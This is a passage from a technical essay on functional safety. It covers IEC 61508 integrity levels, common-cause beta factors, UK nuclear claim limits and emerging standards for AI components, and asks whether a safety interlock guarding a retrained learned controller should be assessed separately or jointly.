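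### Separate requirements for hardware and design faults

IEC 61508 requires more than a low calculated pfd for an integrity level. Each part of the trip must also tolerate a minimum number of hardware faults, and the designers must use methods for avoiding design faults.

If the owner tests the single-channel trip every month instead of every year, its calculated pfd drops to 7.3×10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band. But under the simpler of the two methods Lundteigen describes, a SIL 3 function must tolerate one dangerous fault in each part. One stuck valve still disables this trip, so the owner can claim only SIL 2 for it. She explains that the rule limits reliance on the calculations, because optimistic failure rates can make too simple a design look adequate.

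The standards specify how much effort developers must make against design faults, which increases with the SIL. For example, developers should use certified programming tools at every level, but the standard highly recommends automated checks for error-prone programming constructs only at SIL 3 and 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended method must explain why.

This work doesn't produce a failure probability, and IEC acknowledges that engineers can assess many causes of systematic failure only qualitatively. For example, the slow averaging logic in the furnace trip mishandles 0.2% of demands, twice what SIL 3 allows, but a trip with two channels running that logic could still have a hardware pfd of 5.3×10⁻⁴. If the specification calls for a one-minute average, the developers could also follow every recommended programming method without finding the fault. The trip would then be wrongly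 labelled SIL 3, because the pfd calculation covers only hardware failures.

IEC 61508 gives some credit for using different designs. Two sufficiently independent channels, each developed to the design-fault requirements for SIL 2, can together count as meeting those for SIL 3. A designer can use this allowance only once, so adding more SIL 2 channels doesn't raise the claim to SIL 4. One level corresponds to a tenfold improvement, about what voting among three programs achieved on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The allowance is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb, but only if the assessor takes the independence condition seriously.

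### Choosing a beta factor from a checklist

Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a points checklist for estimating beta, much like the machinery checklist described earlier. Part 6 is guidance, so an owner may use another method. The last column of the table below applies the beta for sensors and valves to the whole two-channel furnace trip, because the trip's logic units contribute few of the failures.

| Score | Beta for logic units | Beta for sensors and valves | Furnace pfd |
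|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% | 1.9×10⁻⁴ |
| 70 to 119 | 1% | 2% | 2.7×10⁻⁴ |
| 45 to 69 | 2% | 5% | 5.3×10⁻⁴ |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% | 9.6×10⁻⁴ |

Even the worst score on the checklist leaves the trip in the SIL 3 band, but the 12% common-cause fraction that Hauge and colleagues suggested for shutdown valves would put it below SIL 3. So an owner who relied on the checklist could take hardly any precautions against common-cause failures and still claim a hardware figure that the field data don't support.

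The resulting beta doesn't cover causes of failure that the trip shares with the controller, but an engineer can use the checklist's questions to look for them.

### The UK nuclear claim limit

A claim limit is the lowest failure probability that an assessor will accept, even if calculations give a lower one. In its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets the limit for common-cause failure of a safety system at about one failure in 100,000 demands. The regulator judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods could reasonably support for a simple system. The figure for a complex or novel system should be higher, perhaps one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. In exceptional cases, an operator may argue for a lower figure.

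Without a limit, four identical furnace channels treated as independent could be credited with a calculated pfd of about 2×10⁻⁸. Adding a beta factor raises the result, but the factor covers only common causes that engineers have seen elsewhere or thought to put on a checklist, so the calculation leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of. Testing can't reliably account for such causes either, because it takes about 300,000 failure-free demands to support even 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, and those demands would have to include the unknown cause.

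The 10⁻⁵ limit is a judgement and has no exact derivation. Littlewood and Rushby relied on limits of this kind when they set the probability of a fault shared by both channels at 10⁻⁵. The lowest probability of failure on demand in the SIL 4 band is also 10⁻⁵, and Lundteigen says engineers treat anything below it as unrealistic for a single safety function. For systems that operate continuously, HSE's *Control systems* gives the lowest claimable rate as 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. It advises site operators to prevent common-mode failures by using different technologies, such as relief valves, and to prefer simple solutions.

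An operator who needs a better figure than the limit has to provide at least two independent safety measures and justify the claim that they differ. More copies of the same channel won't help. If a trip around a learned controller is credited with 10⁻⁵ and faces 50 demands a year, a shared design fault could cause 5×10⁻⁴ accidents a year. The owner can lower that number only by improving the controller so that it makes fewer demands, or by adding a different kind of protection. A filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step is neither simple nor long established, so a regulator who followed the nuclear principles would probably give it less credit than a temperature switch.

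### Standards written for learned components

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report on AI and functional safety. It covers AI used inside safety functions, AI used to design them, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Nemko, a testing and certification company, notes that a technical report provides guidance and sets no mandatory requirements.

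Part 1 of its successor, the TS 22440 series, will set requirements for all three uses and work alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for that part. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same uses, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft of Part 3, gives examples.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses the risk that errors in an AI component make the whole vehicle behave dangerously. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023) is a law covering machinery sold in the European Union. It requires an outside body to assess certain machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour, but only if they perform safety functions. A fixed trip around a learned controller is not in that category, though the regulation's general safety requirements still apply to the machine.

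| Document | Status in late 2026 | Does retraining the controller require a new assessment of the interlock? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Second edition in use since 2016 | Not automatically, but the owner must monitor demands |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | No, because it sets no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development; comments on the Part 3 draft closed in April 2026 | Not settled until publication |
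| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Only as part of reviewing the vehicle's safety argument |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Only if the change counts as a substantial modification |

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for manufacturers to keep re-evaluating the safety argument while their vehicles are in use. If that argument relies on an interlock, retraining the controller is a reason to re-examine the interlock.

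The Machinery Regulation's test is whether somebody has made a substantial modification, which is a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. Retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start therefore doesn't count. However, the manufacturer has to consider in the original risk assessment how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve, which is difficult before the controller is trained.

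IEC 61511 has the most relevant rules, although they weren't written for learned controllers. When specifying the trip, the owner must record the assumed sources and rate of demands. During operation, the owner must monitor the actual demand rate, the causes of demands and the frequency of spurious trips, and investigate if the trip behaves differently than expected. But the mandatory modification procedure applies to changes to the trip itself. For changes to the control system, the standard says only, in a note, that they "can be reviewed" for their effect on the nature or frequency of demands.

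So an owner can retrain the controller, start the furnace and only then learn from the log that the demands have changed. An owner who watches only the total number of demands may miss the change. In the earlier driving example, controller 3 created slightly fewer hazards than controller 2 but had 38% more accidents. The required monitoring of causes could reveal such a shift if the log distinguishes easy hazards from hard ones and includes those the interlock missed.

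### Separate or joint assessment

Morikawa and Matsubara argue for assessing a learned component and its monitor separately. Engineers first analyse and remove common causes of failure and any failures that could spread between the two. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, and develop the monitor to the full integrity level that the learned component would otherwise have needed. Engineers can't trace in detail how retraining changes a network's behaviour, and Morikawa and Matsubara say that any retraining of a learned safety component would require validating the whole system again. Moving the safety requirements to the monitor seems to avoid that work.

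The term "not safety-related" can mislead, though, because the controller's failures still determine how often the trip must act, even if the controller has no assigned integrity level. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* explains that functional safety concerns the equipment together with its control system.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli take the opposite view. They call for the controller and monitor to be assessed together after every change to the controller, because the changed controller may make new mistakes that the monitor handles badly.

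The two positions partly concern different devices. In default traffic, the simulated monitor failed to prevent between 24% and 43% of crashes, while SIL 1 requires a pfd below 10%. An assessor following IEC 61508 would never have assigned the full integrity level to that monitor, so the experiment doesn't refute separate assessment for a device that has earned its rating. But a device's pfd can change after it is rated. The tenfold rise in fast overheats described earlier would move the furnace's averaging logic from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1, though it would still be certified as SIL 2.

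Assessing the trip separately from the controller is sound when the trip can handle every demand the machine can physically produce and the two share no significant cause of failure. The furnace trip could meet that condition if its sensors cover the walls as well as the roof and its limit allows for the fastest heating the burners can deliver. Its only remaining failures would then be random hardware failures, such as a sticking valve, and retraining the controller doesn't affect how often those happen. The owner still has to check the demand rate, because the two-channel trip keeps accidents within one in 10,000 years only if there are no more than about 0.19 dangerous overheats a year. Confirming that a retrained controller stays within this rate takes about 16 furnace-years without a dangerous overheat, but it requires no new work on the trip.

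Engineers need to assess the interlock and the new controller together when the interlock misses some kinds of demand and they don't know which kinds the controller will create. They also need to do so when both rely on the same measurements, or when the controller can keep proposing actions until the interlock accepts one. Emergency braking in traffic usually meets the first condition, because nobody can list every way a car might approach a pedestrian and the braking system can't prevent every collision.

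If engineers know how often the interlock misses each kind of demand, they may not need to retest the controller and interlock together after every change. They can compare the new controller's demands with the old one's and retest only where demands that the interlock sometimes misses have become more common or harder to handle. This comparison still requires evidence from the new controller before it goes into service, and none of the published standards clearly requires that evidence for assessing the interlock.
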